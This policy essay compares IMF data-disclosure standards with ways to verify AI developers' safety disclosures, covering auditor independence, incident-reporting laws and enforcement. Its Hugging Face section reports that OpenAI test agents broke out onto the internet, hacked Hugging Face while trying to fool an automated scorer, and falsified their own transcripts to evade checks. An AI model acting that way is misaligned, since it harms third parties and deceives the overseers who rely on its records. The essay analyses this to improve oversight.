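Auditors may hesitate to upset a company that chooses and pays them. Esther Duflo and fellow economists tested a remedy in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants normally hired their own pollution auditors. For some plants, the economists assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund and had others recheck a sample of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution limit, and the plants reduced their pollution. The experiment does not show how much each change contributed, but an AI regulator could copy all of them, with developers paying into the fund.

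METR avoids the problem of fees but is not fully independent. Gyges (2026) answers the title question of *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* with a flat no. Some METR staff have close social ties to people at AI companies, METR works in a research centre that also hosts some of those people, and Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time. Gyges argues that accounting rules would probably require METR to step aside.

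METR has published criticisms of Anthropic, which suggests that these ties have not silenced it. The criticisms don't show whether METR would be as blunt if Anthropic threatened to end the arrangement. A legal right of access would remove that threat, and rules on shareholdings, personal relationships and later employment would address the ties. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets out the similar principle that evaluators should not hold shares in a company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally.

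Government testers have no client to please, but they answer to ministers. A government that wants its companies to beat foreign rivals might not want to hear that their best model is dangerous. After all, Greece's false figures came from the state. A government testing body would therefore need a legal right to publish its findings without a minister's approval.

#### Capacity

Few people can evaluate a frontier model well, and developers can usually pay them more than a regulator or a charity can. But verification would not require many of them. METR's November assessment took about 27 person-weeks. Doing as much work on six developers every quarter would take about 660 person-weeks a year, or some 15 people working full-time. METR's assessment covered only one question, so checking every row of a disclosure table might take several times as many people, which would still be a small staff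 by the standards of banking supervision.

Developers would also have to assign staff to answer questions and protect their systems. Charnock and colleagues suggest appointing one person to handle evaluators' requests and agreeing on standard terms so that nobody has to negotiate each review from scratch.

Random checks would reduce the work further. Suppose a quarterly report contains 40 figures and auditors recheck eight of them, chosen at random after the developer has filed it. A single false figure has a 20% chance of being among the eight. If the developer falsifies one figure every quarter, the chance that auditors select at least one of them within a year is

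1 − 0.8^4 ≈ 59%

If one report contains three false figures, the chance of catching at least one is about 50% in that quarter alone. These chances are upper limits, because auditors might check a false figure without recognising that it is false. Auditors should check the most dangerous capabilities in every report.

#### Secrecy

Anyone with deep access could leak something. Evaluators might expose weaknesses in a model's safeguards, and those who work with several companies might carry one company's methods to another without meaning to. Some governments withheld data from the IMF partly because of a similar fear that its staff would take the data with them to private-sector jobs.

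Charnock and colleagues borrow from the methods that banks, drug companies and nuclear plants already use to manage such risks. Evaluators could read documents in a secure room, use temporary accounts that record everything they open, and see only what their task requires. They could also work through an interface that shows some of a model's internal signals without giving them a copy of the model. Some newer methods would let outsiders run a calculation on secret data without seeing it, but these remain slow and awkward for large models.

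Anthropic has moved towards the banking approach. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) reports that six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and internal tools under terms Anthropic announced in October 2026. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish and can demand redactions only in categories fixed beforehand, such as customer data, legal advice and details of a model's design. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified.

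Those terms are much better than the ones for the autumn reviews. The November assessment came out three weeks after the announcement, but Anthropic still had the right to redact any non-public information in it. The new categories may also prove broad in practice, since much of the best evidence about how fast models are improving concerns how the company designs them.

Developers can protect secrets from competitors without hiding them from everyone else. A regulator could receive the full assessment and give the redacted evidence to a second evaluator with no connection to the first. That evaluator would publish whether it had reached the same conclusion. Readers would still rely on other people's judgement, but a developer would find it harder to influence two separate evaluators than one.

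## Incident reports

A statistical office has a consumer price figure to publish every month, whether or not prices change. The IMF's tables and calendars depend on this regularity, because it makes a missing figure show up as a gap.

An incident gets into a report only if someone at the developer notices it, decides that it meets the definition and discloses it. An empty row could mean that nothing happened, nobody was looking, the company's lawyers read the definition narrowly or the company chose not to report an incident. The IMF template therefore fits incidents less well than anything else a developer might disclose. A quarterly schedule is also too slow for emergencies, because if an attack happens in July and the regulator learns of it in October, the regulator cannot help stop it.

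### The rules in California, New York and Europe

Lawmakers have written separate rules for incidents. California's are in SB 53, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces as enacted. New York's are in the final version of the RAISE Act, set out in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). The governor signed the act on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The EU's code of practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply, sets deadlines in days.

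| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| What developers must report | Injury or death from stolen or altered model weights, or from loss of control of a model; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model deceiving its developer in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk | The same | Death or serious harm to health; serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental rights law; serious harm to property or the environment; under the code, serious cybersecurity breaches |
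| Near misses | Only in the deception category | Only in the deception category | Only as background to a serious incident |
| Deadline | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours from a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity breaches, 10 for deaths, 15 for other serious harm |
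| Follow-up | Optional | Optional, but the regulator can make rules requiring more | Updates every four weeks, then a final report within 60 days of resolution |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services; a police or safety agency for the 24-hour report | New office in the Department of Financial Services; a police or safety agency for the 24-hour report | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
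| What becomes public | Yearly anonymised totals from January 2027 | Yearly anonymised totals from January 2028 | Nothing routinely |

Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, so anyone who copies them has the model. Both state laws define a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion in property.

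The starting point of each deadline matters as much as its length. SB 53 in California gives developers 15 days from discovering an incident, so a developer that monitors its models badly may have longer to report. A committee analysis for the California Assembly misstates this deadline as 15 days from the incident itself. New York's 72 hours start when a developer has enough facts to reasonably believe an incident has occurred, so it cannot gain time by putting off a formal decision.

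Both state laws cover only incidents involving models trained with more than 10^26 operations. California encourages reports about smaller models but does not require them. Even a fatal incident might therefore fall outside the mandatory rules if the model was below the threshold.

Both states' incident report forms have only four fields: the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short plain statement of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model. Neither has a field for the cause or for what the developer has done about it. The European code requires both, along with the chain of events and the people affected.

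Most incidents would not require even a short report. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, point out that three of the four categories in the state laws require actual harm. Illinois's SB 315 uses the same definition. The fourth category, deception, applies only when several conditions are all met. Arnold and Llerena object that a developer often cannot tell whether an event shows deception or greater risk until someone has investigated it, and a report is supposed to prompt that investigation.

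A much broader definition would bring in more trivial reports, and an emergency office with few AI specialists might miss the serious ones among them. That would be a good reason to keep the form short for minor events, but a weaker reason to leave them out, since the government will probably hear about a fatal incident even without a report.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

A real incident soon tested these rules. In July 2026, OpenAI was evaluating the hacking abilities of its models, including AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision. Agents in the test got out onto the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data.

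OpenAI did not know at the time that its agents were attacking Hugging Face, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The attack began on 11 July, and Hugging Face announced it on 16 July without knowing whose model was responsible, as software developer Willison noted on his blog. OpenAI (2026) acknowledged on 21 July that the agents were its own. Its security team had noticed unusual activity, but Hugging Face had already begun containing the attack when the two companies made contact.

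The next table shows what a standard incident form could have contained one day, fifteen days and three months after Hugging Face's announcement. It uses only information that was public by each date, so OpenAI could have filled in more.

| Field | 17 July | 31 July | 16 October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer and model | Unknown | OpenAI; GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable internal prototype | The same |
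| Setting | Unknown | Internal test of hacking ability, with some safeguards off | The same, with tens of thousands of agents launched |
| Scale | More than 17,000 automated actions | Also four accounts on four other services | About 1,200 agents in contact with one another, of which about 700 joined the attack |
| Apparent aim | Unknown | To steal the answers to the test | Mainly to learn how the test was scored |
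| Harm | Break-in; loss of customer data unclear | Test answers taken from Hugging Face's database | The same |
| Tampering with records | Unknown | Not mentioned | Small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts examined |
| Earlier warning signs | Unknown | Not mentioned | OpenAI had detected irregular activity in May |
| Response | Hugging Face contained the attack | OpenAI shut down the prototype and restricted access to it | Outside investigation published |

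The figure of 17,000 actions comes from Hugging Face's first notice, which the San Francisco broadcaster KQED summarised. Most of the last column comes from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), which METR and another non-profit, Redwood Research, published on 26 August. The investigation covered about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged.

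The main correction was to OpenAI's first statement that the agents had gone after the test answers. Wijk and colleagues found that the attack grew out of a joint effort to fool the automated scorer, and that it seemed aimed mainly at learning how the scorer worked. A company relying on OpenAI's first account might protect the answers better and leave the scorer exposed.

A report filed within 15 days would therefore have given the wrong motive and omitted the contact between agents. Under SB 53, the developer may correct such a report but does not have to. The European code's updates, due every four weeks, are much better suited to an event that takes weeks to understand.

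Even the October column is incomplete. OpenAI limited the outside investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and excluded earlier incidents during training, a later compromise of its own systems, and how well it had investigated and responded. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had to leave much of the reading to AI tools, which they said were often unreliable. As a result, they could describe the agents' behaviour in detail but not what OpenAI's managers knew in May.

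In California's view, none of this reporting was compulsory. At a hearing on 10 August, an official from the Office of Emergency Services said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Mission Local adds that the law also did not cover incidents at Anthropic and Meta that became public around the same time. OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen the law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

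The outside investigation came out sixteen days after the official spoke, and its findings strengthen the case that the attack was reportable. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had researched ways to alter their own transcripts because they wrongly believed the scorer would read them to check for cheating. That looks like deception aimed at the developer's controls. But it would be hard to show that the attack demonstrated a materially greater risk of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The European code seems more likely to cover the attack, since its five-day category includes cyberattacks.

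### Incidents that outsiders collect

Where the law doesn't require incident reports, the public relies mostly on databases. The OECD runs a monitor that uses software to find AI incidents in news coverage. It also tracks hazards, its term for events that could plausibly lead to an incident, so it includes near misses if the press reports them. The AI Incident Database, run by the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative, accepts submissions from anyone, which its editors review. A typical record has a date, a description, links to news reports, and the names of the alleged developer, the organisation using the system and those it harmed.

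Both depend largely on journalists. A chatbot's insult to a celebrity may be recorded within hours, while a model's tampering with a company's internal records may never be. Neither database could have named the developer in the Hugging Face attack before 21 July. Another incident took even longer to come out. Mission Local reports that in early September, Reuters connected OpenAI to agents that had hijacked a German website in May. The number of records also rises when newspapers become more interested in AI, even if AI has become no more dangerous.

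In 2025 the OECD published a common reporting framework that could make such records easier to combine. Its 29 criteria cover what happened and when, the type and severity of the harm, who suffered it, the industry, and details of the AI system such as its task and how independently it acted. Only a few are mandatory, which resembles the IMF's split between prescribed and encouraged data. A regulator could use the framework as its standard form, but the OECD cannot make companies fill it in, just as the IMF cannot make countries publish their debt.

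Few governments have filled that gap. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *A Five-Layer Framework for AI Governance*, wrote that incident reporting lacked legal mandates, shared categories and systematic procedures in most jurisdictions. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, assessed 24 countries for the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing. Only six had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses, compared with sixteen for setting and updating standards.

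The share for incident reporting alone is 25%. The report's summary gives "fewer than 30%", which also covers two other weak areas: controls on how developers deploy models, and the governance of data and supply chains. Seven of the 24 had stable arrangements for warning other countries and holding joint exercises, which matter when a model in one country attacks a company in another.

Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh relied on public information up to 31 August 2026, so they could have missed confidential channels. They also warn against treating the sample as a ranking or applying the results to other countries. A stable arrangement can also be of little use. For example, California has a reporting office, a form and a deadline, but they did not cover the best-known AI incident of the year.

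### Why counts mislead

A better definition would lead to more reports, but the totals could still be misleading. In the invented example below, two developers each publish an honest count of the incidents they have found.

| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Reported incidents | 12 | 3 |
| Sessions | 3 billion | 0.2 billion |
| Reported incidents per billion sessions | 4 | 15 |
| Share of incidents detected | 80% | 20% |
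| Actual incidents | 15 | 15 |
| Actual incidents per billion sessions | 5 | 75 |

A session is one continuous use of a model. Going by the raw counts, A looks four times as bad as B. Once the counts are divided by the number of sessions, B looks almost four times as bad as A. Correcting for detection widens the gap to fifteen times:

actual rate = reported incidents / (share detected × sessions)

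For B, that is 3 / (0.2 × 0.2 billion), or 75 per billion. Both companies had the same number of incidents, but B had far fewer sessions and missed most of its incidents.

Chance also matters when the numbers are this small. If incidents occur independently, the 95% interval for the underlying reported rate is about 3 to 44 per billion for three reported incidents and 2 to 7 per billion for A's twelve. The ranges overlap, so a single quarter's figures would not be enough to tell which developer's rate was higher, even if both detected every incident.

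The share of incidents detected is the hardest number to obtain, because nobody knows how many were missed. An auditor could estimate it from a second source. Suppose the auditor investigates complaints from A's users and confirms ten incidents, eight of which A had already reported. A's estimated share is then 80%. If the auditor confirms five incidents at B, only one of which B had already reported, B's estimated share is 20%, though five is a very small sample. The method also tends to overestimate the share, since users and monitoring software are both likely to detect the most obvious incidents.

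Internal tests have no customers to complain, so the auditor could instead stage harmless incidents during them and count how many the company noticed. Charnock and colleagues describe a related exercise in which David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new weaknesses.

Sessions are also a poor unit for internal use, because a chat may last a minute while an agent may work for days. Agent-hours, the total time agents spend running, would be a fairer measure for long tasks.

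Developers also need a rule for what counts as one incident. The July attack involved about 700 agents, one main victim and accounts on four other services, so a company could report it as one incident, five or 700. California's attorney general, who sued OpenAI in November over the attack, called it one of "80 known incidents", according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). Without a counting rule, nobody can compare that figure with another company's.

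A sensible rule would treat all events with a common cause as one incident, and record the number of agents and victims separately. Severity needs its own scale, or an attack on a hospital would count the same as a misdirected email.

### An urgent report and a dated summary

The IMF's approach becomes useful again if incident reporting has two parts. The first would be an urgent report with no fixed date, modeled on the existing laws. The second would be a quarterly summary, due on an announced date along with the developer's other figures.

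The urgent report should begin as a short notice. Arnold and Llerena suggest that this would be enough when writing more would interfere with stopping the harm, with a fuller report later. New York's deadline of 72 hours after the developer reasonably believes an incident has occurred seems workable for the notice. The developer would then update it every four weeks, as in the European code, until the investigation ended. The full report would answer questions that Arnold and Llerena raise about the Hugging Face case, such as how the company detected the attack, how long that took, and whether similar events had happened before.

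Victims need to be notified sooner than regulators do. Hugging Face spent at least part of July investigating an attacker it could not identify. A developer that suspects its model has entered someone else's systems should therefore tell the owner at once, even before deciding whether the event is legally an incident.

The quarterly summary would cover everything else, including the near misses that no deadline applies to. METR has urged companies to log such events systematically and investigate the most serious, preferably with outside researchers, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. A company with such a log could compile the summary from it fairly cheaply. Each summary would contain:

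- incidents and near misses by type and severity, separating internal use from public products;
- the number of sessions and agent-hours, and how much of each the company monitored;
- the result of the latest test of detection;
- changes to earlier quarters, with reasons.

Developers with nothing to report would still have to file a zero return, a signed statement that they found no incidents. The regulator could then tell a quarter with no known incidents from a missing report, just as IMF software can detect a missing price index. A false return would also be a specific claim that someone could later disprove, whereas a company that filed nothing would have made no claim.

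How much a zero means depends on how hard the company looked. If a developer finds no incidents, the actual rate is, with 95% confidence, no higher than about

3 / (share detected × sessions)

For developer A, with 3 billion sessions and an 80% detection rate, the limit is 1.25 per billion. For B it is 75 per billion, the same as the rate in the example above. B could therefore honestly report zero incidents while its users faced a serious problem, so the summary has to include the number of sessions and the detection rate along with the count.

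Some incidents will be discovered only after the quarter has closed, as Anthropic's fourth break-in was found only after its first search. Developers should revise incident counts as statistical offices revise GDP, leaving the original figure visible. Readers could then see whether a company's first counts were usually too low.

Each developer's figures would also have to be public. California's first yearly report is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, but SB 53 calls for anonymised totals. These protect companies that report honestly, but they can't be used to calculate a single company's rate. Urgent reports contain the most sensitive details and could stay confidential for longer, while the quarterly counts would be published under each developer's name.

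## How the IMF enforces its standards

A disclosure rule needs a response to both missing and false reports. The IMF deals with missing data through its data standards, and with false data mainly through the treaty that every member accepts on joining.

### Three degrees of obligation

| | e-GDDS | SDDS | Article VIII, Section 5 of the treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Countries that choose to take part | Countries that choose to subscribe | Every IMF member |
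| What they must do | Make their best efforts to publish | Publish the required data on time | Supply the required data as accurately as they can |
| Who gets the data | The public | The public | The IMF |
| Heaviest penalty | None | Removal from the SDDS | Expulsion from the IMF |

IMF staff monitor countries' data releases under the e-GDDS but cannot compel them. Once a country has a national data page, staff check its releases every month. Between 2015 and the end of 2021, they sent national authorities more than 2,500 monthly reports. The IMF had also planned to post annual reports on how the e-GDDS was performing, but according to its own Tenth Review, it had posted none by January 2022 because it lacked the resources. Readers could use online tables to look up what each country had promised, but they had no official report on whether it had kept those promises.

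Before the pandemic, the e-GDDS countries with data pages published about 60% of the encouraged categories on time. The share fell to 50% in April 2020. The monthly monitoring did not cover the 43 participants that had no data page in January 2022.

Article VIII, Section 5 legally requires countries to give data to the IMF, but not to publish it. The original list of required data includes gold and foreign exchange holdings, trade, national income and prices. In 2004 the Executive Board added figures on government finances and money, and set out steps for dealing with breaches. One reason was an increase in cases of false reporting, according to the IMF Independent Evaluation Office's *A Brief History of Data and Statistics at the Fund*. In 2024 the Board added central banks' purchases and sales in currency markets, which the data standards only encourage countries to publish. Governments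 can submit such figures in confidence.

The duty does not require members to give details that would reveal the affairs of individual people or companies. Their data must be as accurate as practicable, but a country that lacks the capacity to compile a figure is not in breach, and the IMF gives it the benefit of any doubt. National secrecy laws do not excuse a member from reporting.

The IMF's guidance of January 2026 also treats missing and false data differently. A country that withheld a figure can close the case by supplying it, but a correction alone isn't enough if the country gave a false figure when it could have given a true one.

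### The SDDS timetable

When an SDDS subscriber breaks its undertakings, IMF staff first decide how serious the lapse is. It is serious if required data are missing, incomplete or frequently late. For the reserves template and external debt, any delay is serious. Other problems become serious if staff and the country cannot settle them within six months.

The IMF's SDDS decision then sets out the steps below, timed in months from the day staff tell the country's SDDS coordinator about a serious lapse.

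| Step | Monthly data | Quarterly and annual data |
|---|---|---|
| Staff and the coordinator hold technical talks | Months 0 to 3 | Months 0 to 6 |
| Staff formally start the nonobservance procedure | Month 3 | Month 6 |
| Staff ask the country's representative on the Executive Board for help | Month 6 | Month 9 |
| The IMF's Managing Director writes to the country's governor at the IMF, usually its finance minister or central bank head | Month 9 | Month 12 |
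| The IMF posts a public note | By month 12 | By month 15 |
| The Executive Board considers the case | About month 24 | About month 27 |

The note gives the type of breach, how long it has lasted, and what the country says it will do about it. When the case reaches the Board, the Managing Director recommends removing the country, but the Board can choose another response. A removed country can apply again as a new subscriber.

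Suppose a country stops publishing its monthly reserves template and IMF staff notify it on 1 March 2027. The public note would be due by 1 March 2028, and the Board would take up the case around March 2029. A currency crisis could begin and end before then. But investors could see the gap on the country's data page from the first missed month, so the note would mainly confirm what they already knew.

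A year of private talks makes sense when a statistical office has lost staff or is struggling with new software, but it also lets a government hide bad figures for that year without public criticism from the IMF.

#### Emergencies

The IMF added a force majeure clause in 2022, after the pandemic had delayed data in all 77 SDDS and SDDS Plus economies. Staff recorded 275 cases of missing data between April 2020 and September 2021. In about 60% of these, the data were published less than 15 days late. Only 4% were still outstanding when the IMF reviewed them.

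Under the clause, staff can suspend the nonobservance procedure after an extreme natural disaster, extreme civil unrest, a war or a public health disaster. They must post a public note within a week of telling the coordinator. The first suspension can last up to 12 months, and extensions can bring the total to 36 months. If the country still has not published the data by then, technical talks begin and the ordinary timetable applies. For a monthly series, the Board might therefore not consider removal until about five years after the suspension began.

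Under the clause, the IMF posts a public note within days if an earthquake stops a country from publishing, but the note can take a year if the country refuses to publish.

### How often the IMF has acted

The IMF did not use the procedure between revising it in 2012 and January 2022. Staff last used the older version in July 2012, for a problem that had begun earlier. The Tenth Review does not name the country involved. The IMF appears never to have removed a subscriber.

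The IMF sees the lack of penalty cases as a sign of success. Subscribers generally have capable statistical offices, and staff settle most problems in talks, so the Tenth Review calls the system largely "self-policing". This is plausible, since average timeliness has stayed above 90% on Quast's index. But the fact that no country has faced the penalty is weak evidence that it deters late publication, because the same countries might have published on time without it.

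Russia, which had subscribed to the SDDS in January 2005, put the system to a harder test in March 2022, when its customs service stopped publishing import and export statistics as sanctions mounted over the invasion of Ukraine. The service's head, Vladimir Bulavin, defended the decision as a way to avoid misleading estimates and speculation, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Resumes Publication of Trade Statistics After Year-Long Pause* (2023). FREE Policy Briefs' *Russia's Data Warfare* (2023) describes such secrecy as an attempt to hide the effect of sanctions and notes that the SDDS obliged Russia to report several of the figures concerned.

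The SDDS did not require Russia to publish all the data it withheld. The Bank of Russia says on its *External Sector Statistics* page that it has suspended publication of its schedule of payments due on foreign debt. The SDDS only encourages countries to publish such schedules, so Russia could withdraw this one without breaking the standard. Monthly totals for imports and exports are compulsory and due within eight weeks, so their absence was a serious lapse unless another Russian agency was publishing them.

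Russia's customs service announced in March 2023 that it would resume publication. If IMF staff had notified Russia of a lapse in April 2022, the public note would have been due by April 2023, a month after that announcement. There is no sign that the IMF posted one. Staff can accept war as an emergency, but the IMF introduced that clause for circumstances beyond a government's control, and withholding the data was a policy that a senior official openly defended. A subscriber can therefore hide a required series for about a year, resume publication, and never face a public finding.

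### Argentina's inflation figures

Argentina kept publishing data, but its figures were wrong. Analysts accused its government of understating inflation from early 2007, for political gain and to save money on inflation-linked debt, according to VCPost's *IMF says Argentina meets targets for more accurate data* (2014). GlobalCapital's *Argentina the cost of under-reporting inflation* reports that the national statistics agency, INDEC, put 2011 inflation at 9.5%, while independent economists put it at 23%.

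A gap this large saved the government a lot of money. If it owed 100 pesos on a bond whose value rises with consumer prices, two years of 23% inflation should raise the debt to about 151 pesos. At the official rate of 9.5%, it would owe only about 120, a fifth less. Understated inflation can also make an economy seem to grow faster, because statisticians calculate real growth by removing price rises from the value of output.

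Few people in Argentina believed the official inflation rate. Provincial governments and Torcuato di Tella University published their own estimates, some as high as 25%, according to the International Business Times' *IMF Throws Down The Gauntlet Against Argentina's Sketchy Stats*. Business Insider's *The IMF Has Put Argentina On The Road To The Worst Punishment* reports that the government fined statisticians who contradicted INDEC. The government's own approach to wages showed that it didn't believe the official rate either. That rate was 10.8% for 2012, yet LatinNews' *Wage negotiations reveal extent of inflation* (2013) describes the labour ministry trying to hold pay rises to 20%, nearly twice as much.

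#### From breach to censure

The IMF had little contact with Argentina during these years. Its Board had last held a regular consultation on the country in July 2006, according to an IMF country page (2012). Argentina was not borrowing from the IMF and refused to let IMF officials in for annual reviews.

The Board found Argentina in breach of Article VIII, Section 5 in July 2011, more than four years after the accusations began. In February 2012 it gave the government 180 days to take specific measures to improve its price and GDP data, according to the International Statistical Institute's *Update on the Situation with the Argentine CPI*. In September it regretted the lack of progress and issued a formal statement of concern (IMF, 2012).

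The IMF then issued a declaration of censure against Argentina on 1 February 2013 and set a new deadline of 29 September (IMF 2013). Argentina was the first country it had censured for inaccurate data, as AS/COA's *Argentina's Return to Honest Accounting Is More Than Just Numbers* notes.

Censure is a public reprimand and takes away neither money nor votes. If a country still does not comply, the IMF can bar it from borrowing. After another six months, the IMF can start to suspend the country's voting rights, and it can eventually expel the country. A ban on borrowing would have had little short-term effect on Argentina, since it was not borrowing.

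The IMF never went beyond censure. In February 2014, *Argentina Evolución Económica* (IMF, 2014) still warned that inaccurate price and GDP figures were impairing IMF staff's analysis. That December, the IMF (2014) recognised that Argentina had taken every step due by the end of September, although many private economists still distrusted the data. In 2015, the IMF's Board found that Argentina had not finished some of the next steps and gave it another year.

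#### A new government

A new government took office in Argentina in December 2015 and rebuilt the statistics agency with the IMF's technical help. The IMF's Board accepted the GDP figures in August 2016, and by the end of that month the IMF was ready to lift the censure in November if progress continued (IMF 2016). On 9 November the Board accepted the consumer price index too. The IMF then lifted the censure, three years and nine months after imposing it and almost ten years after the first accusations (IMF 2016). Its Managing Director, Christine Lagarde, credited the new government.

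As in Greece, the decisive change came with a new government that had no reason to defend its predecessor's numbers. The censure kept the problem on the Board's agenda, and the IMF's demands gave the new officials a list of problems to fix. It is impossible to know whether pressure alone would eventually have made the old government change course.

The IMF has since tried to speed up the early stages. Under the 2026 guidance, the Managing Director should normally send a formal letter within about 12 months of staff first noticing a problem. All steps up to the country's deadline for replying should take no more than 18 months, and staff should move faster if a country is unwilling rather than unable to comply. The Board then has 90 days to consider the Managing Director's report. If staff had started that timetable in early 2007, the Board could have considered Argentina's case by about the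 end of 2008 instead of in 2011. The guidance does not shorten the later stages, which took more than five years for Argentina.

### What the SDDS monitors could see

Argentina subscribed to the SDDS, the IMF's main standard for publishing data, throughout the almost four years in which the IMF publicly censured the country over its inflation and GDP data. The IMF did not use the SDDS nonobservance procedure between August 2012 and January 2022, so it took no formal action against Argentina under the standard during the censure.

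IMF staff write a report each year on every subscriber to the Special Data Dissemination Standard. The *Annual Observance Report of the Special Data Dissemination Standard for 2018* on Russia, for example, has tables with a row for each data category and a column for each period. A tick means the figure met the deadline, and a number shows how many days late it was. Russia's data on official reserves were late three times that year, by three, seven and eight days, and its general government accounts were 16 days late. Other tables compare release dates with the announced dates and show when Russia last certified its metadata.

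The report also has a section on quality, but nobody recalculated any figures for it. The section records that Russia had explained its methods and sources, refers to an earlier data quality assessment, and quotes IMF economists' view that the data were "broadly adequate for surveillance".

In a table that records only timeliness, staff would give Argentina's false inflation figure of 9.5% a tick if it came out on time, but would mark an accurate figure of 23% as late if it came out a week after the deadline. They could apply the rules correctly and still rate the false figure higher.

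The metadata rules offered one way to challenge a false price index. If a country secretly changed how it measured prices, IMF staff could start the nonobservance procedure because the country's published description of its method was wrong. But staff would first have to find out what the country's statisticians had done, which is difficult if the government will not cooperate.

### False data in loan programmes

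The IMF has more power over countries that want to borrow from it. Ukraine misreported its reserves from 1996 to 1998, partly through circular transactions that made them look larger. The IMF Independent Evaluation Office recounts that the misreporting came to light days before the Board was due to consider a new loan. Almost $700 million of the reserves could not readily be used, which left less than $300 million, and the IMF had to redesign the programme immediately. In 2010, the IMF made an independent statistical office a condition of its loan to Greece.

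Even with borrowers, the IMF has usually been lenient. Between 2000 and March 2015 it dealt with 62 cases of false data in its loan programmes. It treated 11 as trivial, granted waivers in 38 and required corrective action, usually early repayment, in only 13. Some of the waivers may have been justified, since a wrong figure can be an honest mistake.

### Leaving the SDDS

A country can leave the SDDS at any time by notifying the Managing Director. It does not have to give a reason or wait out a notice period, and the IMF immediately removes the country's metadata from its website. A subscriber that expected a public note could therefore leave before the IMF posted it. It would still have to give the IMF data under Article VIII, Section 5, unless it also left the IMF.

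Between May 2015 and January 2022, the only subscribers to leave this tier were the nineteen countries that moved up to the SDDS Plus.

Subscribers may stay because lenders reward membership. Argentina's case suggests that staying can also be easy, even for a government that publishes false figures. The IMF took no action under the SDDS when Argentina published a false price index on time, and it took more than four years to find a breach of the treaty. Withholding the index would have been a serious lapse that IMF software could detect within weeks.

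## Whether disclosure by AI developers can be enforced

The IMF could censure Argentina for false inflation figures, but it could not search the statistics agency's files or fine anyone. A government can demand a company's documents, question its executives under oath, fine it and stop it from selling its product. An AI developer cannot claim sovereignty, and it cannot end its duties by sending a letter, as a country that subscribes to the SDDS can.

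These powers help only if the law gives developers duties that a regulator can check. So far, lawmakers have mostly let developers decide what to measure.

### The laws in California, New York and Europe

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* describes it as an attempt to turn years of voluntary commitments into something the public can monitor and the state can enforce. Each large developer must publish and follow a framework for limiting catastrophic risks, and must publish a summary of its risk assessments when it releases a new frontier model.

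Botero and Zweifel-Keegan's *The new frontier* identifies California and New York as the first states to pass laws of this kind. Illinois has since passed one, and the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares all three. The European Union's AI Act goes further by requiring developers of the most capable models to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods.

| | California | New York | European Union |
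|---|---|---|---|
| Public at release | Summary of risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators | Much the same | Under the code of practice, a summary of the model report where this helps to manage risk |
| Regulator only | Summaries of risks from internal use | Much the same | Full model report; further documents and access to the model on request |
| False statements | Banned if they matter and were not reasonable and in good faith | Much the same | Fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to official requests |
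| Permitted redactions | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security | Much the same | Public summaries can leave out sensitive details |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Who enforces it | Attorney general | Attorney general | European Commission |
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties in August 2025, fines in August 2026 |

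The fines in California's SB 53 apply only to large developers. A smaller company that trains a frontier model must publish a basic report and avoid false statements, but the law sets no fine for breaking either rule. For a company just above the $500 million revenue threshold for large developers, the maximum fine for one violation is 0.2% of a year's revenue. In Europe, a developer with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of €600 million. The European Commission can also test a model itself and order a developer to restrict or withdraw it.

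The text of SB 53 that AGORA reproduces contains two further concessions. Developers can redact published documents without prior approval, though they must keep the original for five years and, as far as security allows, describe what kind of information they removed and why. They can also replace the normal three-month schedule for summaries of internal risks with another "reasonable schedule" by telling the state in writing.

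None of these laws appears to have led to a fine yet. New York's has not taken effect, and the Commission has had the power to fine for only four months. In California, the Midas Project made its first allegation in February 2026, over OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI denied the allegation (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). The group's complaint about missing risk ratings followed in September. California has announced no penalty over either.

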